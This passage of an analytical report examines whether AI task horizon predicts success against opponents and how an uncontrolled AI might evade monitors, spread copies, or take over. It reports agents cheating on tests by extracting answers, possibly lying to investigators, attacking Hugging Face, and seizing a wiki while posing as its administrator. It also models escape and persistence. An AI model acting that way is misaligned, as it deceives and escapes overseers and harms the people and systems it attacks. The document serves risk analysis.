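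Training can improve one factor while worsening another. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at basic language modelling. However, the sample was only 29 models, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

Epoch AI looked for a second component in newer data and found one that was borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

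Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at maths.

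In a deep world, an agent that learned to do a month of software work would also get better at outwitting a security team, whereas in a contingent world it might not, unless its developer trained it for that or something similar.

Task horizon is closely related to the general factor. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) found that a combined capability score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in METR's horizons among 14 recent reasoning models. Individual benchmarks predict horizon less well, accounting for a median of 62% of the variation, according to notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

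The loading for opposed skill, however, is unknown. A factor analysis can estimate loadings only for the tests it includes, and none of Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks, Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks or Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests a model against an opponent who adapts.

### METR's assessment of internal agents

The best direct evidence that task horizon does not predict performance against opponents is METR's assessment of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. METR found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries, skills they would need against people trying to stop them.

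METR also asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. But it also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were therefore judged more capable of starting a deployment unopposed than of sustaining one against active opposition.

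In a related test, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately with that access. Current models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to disable or fool the monitors.

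METR based its assessment on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and reports of real-world performance. Because the assessment is an informed judgement about mixed evidence, it includes no stealth score to plot against task horizon. It also predates the GPT-6 models, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

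The assessment is good evidence of how well models perform against opponents, but weaker evidence of how strongly that skill correlates with their other skills. Models could be bad at stealth and still improve at it as their other skills improve. A METR note gives a more extreme example of a gap between skill levels: Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of hours on software tasks but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even if models with longer horizons tend to do better against opponents, that correlation alone would not show how long a horizon a model needs to win.

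### Messy tasks

In METR's original study of horizons, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy test, and scored the "messiness" of each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many it had. The features include an environment that changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing, and competition against agents or programs that actively exploit the agent's mistakes. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored more than 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

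Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in success rate that length did not explain.

These figures allow a crude estimate of how much opposition might lower an agent's success rate. Putting defenders on a network would add perhaps five points: the environment changes by itself, opponents exploit mistakes, some mistakes are irreversible, the agent cannot return to its starting position, and it is hard to tell whether the agent caused a failure. At 8 percentage points each, these would lower the success rate by about 40 percentage points, so an agent that succeeded 80% of the time on the undefended network would succeed about 40% of the time on the defended one.

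This calculation weights every feature equally, although a skilled opponent could easily matter more than all the other features combined. The researchers also chose the features partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time, so the penalty may be smaller for newer models.

The trend in success rates gives more reason to think that task horizon predicts performance against opponents. On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that newer models had improved greatly on the few tasks that involve defeating an opposing strategy. If opposition affects agents as other kinds of messiness do, it lowers their success rates at any given time without slowing their improvement. But none of these tasks had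 a live opponent, and METR says that none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a human.

A small experiment in the same study suggests that obstacles can affect people and agents differently. The researchers took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to look in. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts instead of 34%, apparently because the original hint had led it to search for a phrase that wasn't in the files. With only about a hundred runs in total, o1's improvement could be due to chance, but the longer human time would have implied a fall in its success rate.

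### Correlations that come only from progress

Any two abilities that improve with each generation of AI models will be correlated across generations, even if one has no effect on the other. In the same way, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling.

Suppose models improve at two skills by one unit a year, and each model also differs from the trend by random amounts, which are independent for the two skills and have a variance of one third. For models released evenly over a period of $T$ years, the trend adds a variance of $T^2/12$ to each skill, so the correlation between them is

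$$r = \frac{T^2/12}{T^2/12 + 1/3}$$

This gives a correlation between the two skills of 0.9 over six years, 0.2 over one year, and zero among models released on the same day. If you already know a model's release date, knowing how good it is at the first skill doesn't help you predict the second, even though the first would look like an excellent predictor in six years of data.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the benchmarks it compared, but it warns that benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations, and gives METR's horizons as an example. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Donahue's 97.7% is probably inflated for the same reason, though less so because it covers a shorter period.

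Comparing models of the same date avoids this trap. Krakauer did something similar for ordinary benchmarks by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. The general factor explained 90% of the variation before this subtraction and 77% of what was left after it. So models that score higher than their release date predicts on one benchmark usually do so on others, and the general factor does not just reflect release date. Some of the remaining variation may reflect cost, because developers release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones.

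Krakauer also split the models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores for models from the year to March 2024, 80% for those from the following six months and 64% for later ones. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation, as developers began training models to reason at length. But the last figure comes from only four models, and unrelated scores could easily produce a number that high in so small a sample. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are insufficient.

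The hijacking competition of late 2025 is the closest thing to a same-date comparison of skill against opponents. In that competition, the link between capability and resistance to hijacking was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### When both sides improve

Even a perfect measure of an agent's skill would not predict its results if its opponents were improving too. Suppose that an attacker's chance of winning depends on its own horizon, $h_A$, and on the horizon of the AI that the defenders use, $h_D$:

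$$P(\text{attacker wins}) = \sigma\big(a \log_2 h_A - d \log_2 h_D + c\big)$$

Here $a$ is how much each doubling of horizon helps the attacker, $d$ is how much it helps the defender, and $c$ covers everything else, such as a head start. If $a$ and $d$ are equal, both sides can go from a two-hour horizon to a 64-hour one without changing who wins. The attacker's horizon would then have no correlation with its win rate over those years, even though a longer horizon would always help.

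If the two values differ, general progress favours the side with the larger value. For example, if the contest starts even, with $a = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, the attacker wins 62% of the time after five doublings on both sides. With the values swapped, it wins 38%. Nobody has measured either value. They may well differ, since the small Alias Robotics model was hopeless at attack but adequate at routine defence.

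The western regional final of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition may be an example of both sides improving. At the time of the March 2025 event, the longest horizon METR had measured for a Claude model was 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. By the March 2026 event, it was about 12 hours. Claude finished only one place higher in 2026, perhaps because the students and the red team were by then using Claude too.

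Researchers can hide this problem by testing each new model against the same old defender. The win rate then rises with task horizon, which seems to confirm the prediction, but real defenders would have updated their tools. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that ratings based on winning chances don't translate into anything outside the contest. Going from a 50% to a 73% chance of beating an opponent doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

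### Models with both kinds of result

Few models have both a published horizon and a result against some kind of opposition. The table lists the clearest cases.

| Model | 50% horizon | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 minutes | People trying to hijack it | Took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59 minutes | Journalists using an AI-run shop | Gave goods away and ended over $1,000 in debt |
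| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | People trying to hijack it | Took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | People trying to hijack it | Took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Evasion tasks | Succeeded 51% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | AI defenders, company network | Won 10 of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | AI defenders, military network | Won 0 of 10 runs |
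| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Evasion tasks | Succeeded 52% of the time |

The results have no common scale, so a correlation across the whole table would be meaningless. Only rows with the same opposition are comparable. In the hijacking competition, the model with the shortest horizon was the easiest to hijack, as predicted. With three models, this would happen by chance a third of the time.

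The evasion tasks are evidence against the idea that task horizon predicts performance against opponents. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is roughly three and a half times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra was barely better at avoiding detection. However, there are only a few of these tasks, and the opposition in them is weak.

Opus 4.6 won every run on one network and none on the other. Its task horizon was the same on both, so the difference must come from the networks and their defences. Payne's simulated nuclear crises also suggest that results depend on the conditions, because a different model did best when there was a deadline. If that reversal was more than luck, no single number for each model, such as task horizon, could have predicted both rankings.

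The figures in the horizon column are also uncertain, particularly the highest ones. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) when it counted attempts at cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6.

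Which figure is more relevant to a conflict is debatable. An uncontrolled agent would not be bound by rules, so skill at finding loopholes might help it. But some of Sol's cheating consisted of extracting hidden test material and expected answers, which exist only in tests. The higher figure therefore probably overstates what the model could do against real opponents.

Models other than Sol also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR also had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of that length and used estimates for the rest.

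*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do. That training could lengthen a model's horizon without improving its general capability to a similar degree, which would make horizon a worse guide to skills that developers had not trained. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the particular curve METR fits, which is a separate issue from the choice of topics.

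A proper test would put many models released at about the same time against the same opponents. If the true correlation between task horizon and success against opponents were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.73, Epoch AI's median for ordinary benchmarks, they would need about 12. Testing 12 is feasible if researchers include smaller and open-weight models, but they might then learn little about differences among the best models.

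### Floor, ceiling or rough date

A long horizon does not guarantee any minimum level of performance against opponents. Opus 4.6 captured no flags on the small networks when AI defenders covered every machine. Similarly, KataGo has lost to a beginner-level program even though its average strength at Go is superhuman.

Horizon works better as an upper bound on performance against opponents, because an agent that cannot do a task unopposed will rarely do it against opposition. An agent with a two-hour horizon and the same slope as in the first section's example ($\beta = 0.6$) has a predicted chance of about 12% of completing a task that takes people 20 hours. Competent defenders should only lower that chance.

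This ceiling is approximate. An agent with a 12% chance of success would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 72% of the time. It could also find a shortcut that makes the task much shorter than it was for the people METR timed, or meet defenders who damage their own systems. A ceiling based on software tasks may also be too high for hacking. For Opus 4.6, the same formula predicts a 39% chance of completing a 20-hour attack, but the model never finished AISI's The Last Ones, even with no defenders.

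The most defensible use of horizon is to give a rough date. If opposition divides an agent's effective horizon by a constant factor $k$, opposed performance follows the same trend with a delay of

$$\text{delay} = \log_2 k \times \text{doubling time}$$

With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold penalty causes a delay of about 12 months, and a hundredfold penalty about 24. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the delays are about 23 and 47 months. A tenfold error in the penalty therefore moves the date by only about one or two years, if the penalty stays constant.

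The messiness analysis gives some support for a constant penalty, but only on tasks without live opponents. If defenders adopt better AI as quickly as attackers do, the penalty will grow with the horizon, and the delay could lengthen indefinitely. If defenders are slow to adopt it, the penalty could shrink and the date would come sooner.

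## How much opposition an uncontrolled AI would have to defeat

A common reassuring argument assumes that people would notice an AI system was out of control and act together in time to oppose it. The system would then have to defeat them in a sustained contest, which current agents look poorly equipped to do.

To stop an uncontrolled AI, people have to notice the problem, act in time, and win the contest that follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have a 90% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of acting in time if they notice, and a 90% chance of winning if they act. Their chance of stopping the system is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%. A system that would lose nine contests out of ten still gets away about 43% of the time, mostly because people don't notice or don't act in time. The outcome therefore depends on more than the agent's skill against opponents.

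How much opposition a system would have to defeat also depends on what it is trying to do. A few copies running on hidden servers count as a loss of control if nobody can readily remove them. Those copies may only need to avoid being found, which would be far easier than overpowering governments.

### Would people notice?

People eventually noticed the agents in the July intrusion and in AISI's test, but the record includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often agents go unnoticed. Whoever notices also has to tell the people who could respond. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes a separate incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and, from late May, posed as its administrator. The public learned of this in September, though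 OpenAI seems to have known long before.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with each other. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could rely on them to prevent an attack. Rebels mostly wait to attack a government until they see a chance to win together, and AI systems might likewise behave well while their numbers grew. An occasional theft or lie by an AI would look like an ordinary malfunction.

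Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that one that broke the law to complete an errand would be shut down and redesigned immediately. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and they say better AI also helps people detect it.

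OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 only partly fits this, because its staff reacted to the bad behaviour too slowly to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A system that behaved well until it no longer needed people's trust would be even harder to catch this way.

AI can help people investigate an attack, but there are good reasons for people to keep checking its results. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that one of the outside investigators' AI analysts played down an agent's use of stolen credentials, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the attacking agents' own message board. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them in its analysis. Albergotti's title still goes too far, because the investigators caught the mistake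 about the board, and a different AI model had helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in hours.

### Would they act together and in time?

In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the policy research organisation RAND, participants played the senior officials who advise an American president on national security and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack. About one week into the game's timeline, RAND told them that investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide with no known motive. The participants' discussions showed that establishing who was responsible would be essential to an international response.

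A week is a plausible assumption. In the real intrusion, OpenAI discovered its agents' role seven days after Hugging Face had locked them out. But those agents barely tried to hide from people. If a system made its attack look like the work of a foreign government, officials could prepare for the wrong conflict and perhaps distrust the countries whose help they needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less optimistic about governments than about defence in general. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government bodies among the systems that are poorly defended now.

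However, people don't always have to act together. Hugging Face could evict intruders from its own machines without a treaty, and OpenAI could stop its own model. Coordination matters once copies run in several countries or on computers whose owners don't want to switch them off. The premise is therefore fairly safe while one company still hosts the system, but doubtful once the system has spread.

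### Winning by cunning or by numbers

Among those who think an AI system could win, the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises superior ability. His book *Superintelligence* attributes "cognitive superpowers" to a hypothetical system far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky's summary of these includes hacking, manipulating people, making money, inventing weapons and designing better AI. Strategic ability may matter most, because a good enough planner would never start a takeover that people could detect and stop. People might therefore not know they were in a conflict until the system had weapons they could not resist.

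No test of current agents against active opposition provides evidence that they have anything like the strategic ability Bostrom describes. METR judged the best internal models of early 2026 to be weak at strategy and stealth. But this ability is hard to test for, since a system that had it would avoid failures that people could see and study.

Karnofsky doesn't think AI systems would need such abilities. If they were only as capable as people, they could win by being numerous. The calculation uses estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, adjusted for an early arrival of human-level AI, around 2036. Training the system takes about $10^{30}$ computer operations, and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run

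$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of work} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on each one.

The weakness in Karnofsky's argument is that his 300 million copies run on the developer's computers, while an escaped system would have only the hardware it could rent or steal. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, enough for ten copies by Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each one needs. Ten million copies would need a million such chips. It is hard to see how anyone could take over that many without their owners noticing.

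The argument from numbers is stronger if people run the copies themselves, which Karnofsky expects because it would be profitable. The argument then depends on whether the copies would cooperate against their owners. The July intrusion is some evidence that they could, since agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other found a way to work together. Platformer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems are better than people at coordinating and much faster. But the July agents' cooperation was patchy, and they were pursuing a test score. A coalition that had to keep a secret for years would need far more discipline.

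### The case for the defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided people, because what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and people have always gained power through tools. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can keep it from becoming dangerously powerful by limiting what systems can access, monitoring them, and installing circuit breakers that halt them automatically.

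Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would have a decisive edge in most of the skills on Bostrom's list. Few real tasks reward fast calculation the way games like chess do, and where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they can build narrow automated tools for it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that existing tests of AI persuasion are weak evidence about persuading people to act against their interests, because the subjects give up nothing, or at most something like a £20 bonus.

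If the prediction about persuasion is right, an AI system would struggle to recruit people for something obviously harmful to them, but it might not need to. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test tried to get a maintainer to accept what looked like a useful bug fix, and many of an uncontrolled system's requests could look just as harmless to the people who received them.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. They can examine the inside of a misbehaving model and put several layers of protection between it and anything important. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor point to earlier automated bug-finding tools, which have exceeded human ability for years and are free to anyone. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to the software.

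The same essay also describes a less encouraging precedent. For a time, the first internet worms gave attackers such an advantage that teenagers could take down major websites. Defenders recovered, and the worms had no way of using their temporary advantage to prevent this. An AI system, however, might use a few months of advantage to secure computers, money and allies, so even if the balance between attack and defence favoured people in the long run, that could come too late.

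Karnofsky also objects to relying on AI for defence because the defending systems might side with the attacker. If every company used models with similar hidden goals, having many companies would be little protection. Sol's charitable readings of the agents it was investigating are a mild example of how this could start, though they don't show that it wanted the agents to succeed. The argument for the defenders also excludes military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs its own analysis. That gap would be serious if a contest ended in the use of force.

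Kapoor and Narayanan's latest long essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), responds to the summer's incidents. They present it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences that could stop a hostile AI system from doing harm would also protect people against criminals, hostile states or a company using an obedient AI system. Both communities could accept this argument.

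### Removing copies that have spread

A system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would face different opposition. AISI breaks this into tasks such as obtaining accounts and passing identity checks, getting the model's weights out, running copies that can make further copies, and keeping access to them. An agent that failed at any essential task would need help to continue. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports a 2026 finding by Palisade Research that AI models can copy themselves onto other machines without human assistance. That is an important step, but a copy does not escape shutdown if administrators soon delete it.

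Whether the copies would last can be worked out roughly as for an infectious disease. Call each group of computers running the system a site, and let

$$R = \frac{\text{average time before people remove a site}}{\text{average time a site takes to establish another}}$$

If $R$ is below 1, the sites die out. Suppose a site takes 30 days to establish another. If people removed each site after 14 days, the median time that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, $R$ would be about 0.47, and a hundred sites would establish only about 88 more before the last one disappeared. If removal took 122 days, the median for espionage cases, $R$ would be about 4, and the sites would multiply rapidly.

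The 30-day figure is a guess, and detecting an intruder does not remove it. The model also treats each site as a separate search, when in practice one seized computer might reveal the others, or one software update might shut the system out of thousands of machines. Either would help the defenders. But a single country that protected its sites could keep the system running indefinitely, and a stored copy of the weights uses no computing power and could sit unnoticed until someone or something ran it.

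If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, considers a system that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The study examines three extreme responses that, in principle, could be carried out quickly by one actor alone:

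- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground, could disable electronics over a wide area. It would not distinguish the AI's computers from a hospital's, shielded machines might survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosion for an attack on them.
- A global internet shutdown would cut copies off from each other, but not stop the ones already running. It would also cut off the defenders, along with payments and much of the economy, and the internet has no central switch.
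- A specialised tool AI could hunt for the rogue system and disable it. This would do the least damage if it worked, but somebody would have to build and test it beforehand, and make sure that it stayed under control itself.

The first two would do so much damage that governments would probably hesitate until the danger was beyond doubt. A system that kept its visible harm low enough to leave room for doubt might never face them. Karnofsky imagines a similar case in which AI systems acquire a protected base with enough weapons and human allies that governments are reluctant to attack it, as they are with many small countries.

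### Losing control without a fight

People might also give an AI system most of what it needs without being deceived. They could gradually hand over research, management and security work because the system was good at it, and by the time they wanted control back, they might depend on it too much to switch it off.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They expect regulation to help where markets fail. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment, which means making AI share its developers' aims. The market argument seems right about visible errors, but it is much weaker for a system that does excellent work and has aims its users don't know about, since customers would have every reason to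 give it more to do.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". An expanded version of the post adds that the AIs would take over the AI company first. Another jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to maintain a hidden rogue deployment. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of establishing one within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

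From there, the agents could compromise the monitoring meant to find them and recruit newer models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the company would be delegating more of its work to AI. If governments and militaries came to depend on the same systems, the agents might eventually be able to seize power by force. METR had found earlier in 2026 that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, but in Cotra's scenario the agents try to prevent such an effort from starting.

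The 50% is an impression of distance along the route, not a probability or a share of the time remaining, and the remaining half could contain the hardest part. Cotra's comparison is mainly about what agents are inclined to do, and the July agents were never tested against a determined, full-strength attempt to remove them. The comparison is good evidence that agents' misbehaviour had become much more ambitious in six months, but weaker evidence of whether they could complete the rest of the route.

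Readers of the post raised some of the same doubts. One listed possible mechanisms, from biological weapons to a sudden robot coup, and thought most of them could not be carried out within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden deployment. A third asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on isolated machines. Isolation would be a sensible precaution for a hacking test, but a company can't isolate agents it relies on to do its work.

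Another reader suspected that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and Moody similarly objects that calling agents "rogue" is unhelpful anthropomorphism. The agents' motive affects how much resistance people should expect. Agents pursuing a good score may stop when the test ends, as most of the July agents seem to have done, whereas agents trying to keep running would have a reason to come back. But even an agent with no wish for independence can cause trouble. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training already rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, which gives the models a motive to mislead people about it.

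Platformer quotes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Cotra, that the agents had enough access at OpenAI to set up a lasting hidden deployment or copy their own weights out. Patel doubts that they did either, but he pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule it out. No published account describes such an event, though a thorough search that found nothing would be more reassuring than the lack of a report.

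### What each side would have

People start with nearly all the physical assets, including the data centres, the power supply and the chip factories. The law also lets them seize equipment, freeze bank accounts and arrest anyone who helps the AI. They number in the billions, though only a few security staff may be able to act in the early hours of an incident.

An AI system's advantages are that it can copy itself, act quickly and hide, but it would have trouble doing all three at once. More copies need more hardware, and whoever pays for that hardware may check it. Fast, widespread activity sets off alarms, and recruiting human allies means telling people things they could report. A system that stayed hidden would probably have to grow slowly, which would give people more time to find it by chance.

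People's advantages are also less secure than they look. A company could own every machine its AI used and still have little knowledge of, or control over, what ran on them if the AI wrote the security software, reviewed the logs and advised the managers. To regain control, the company would have to do much of its work without AI for a while, which would be more disruptive the more it had delegated. On July 19, OpenAI was able to deal with the agents on its network by ending one set of test runs and cutting off access. But a company that depended on its agents for most of its research would have to be willing to stop that research to oppose them.
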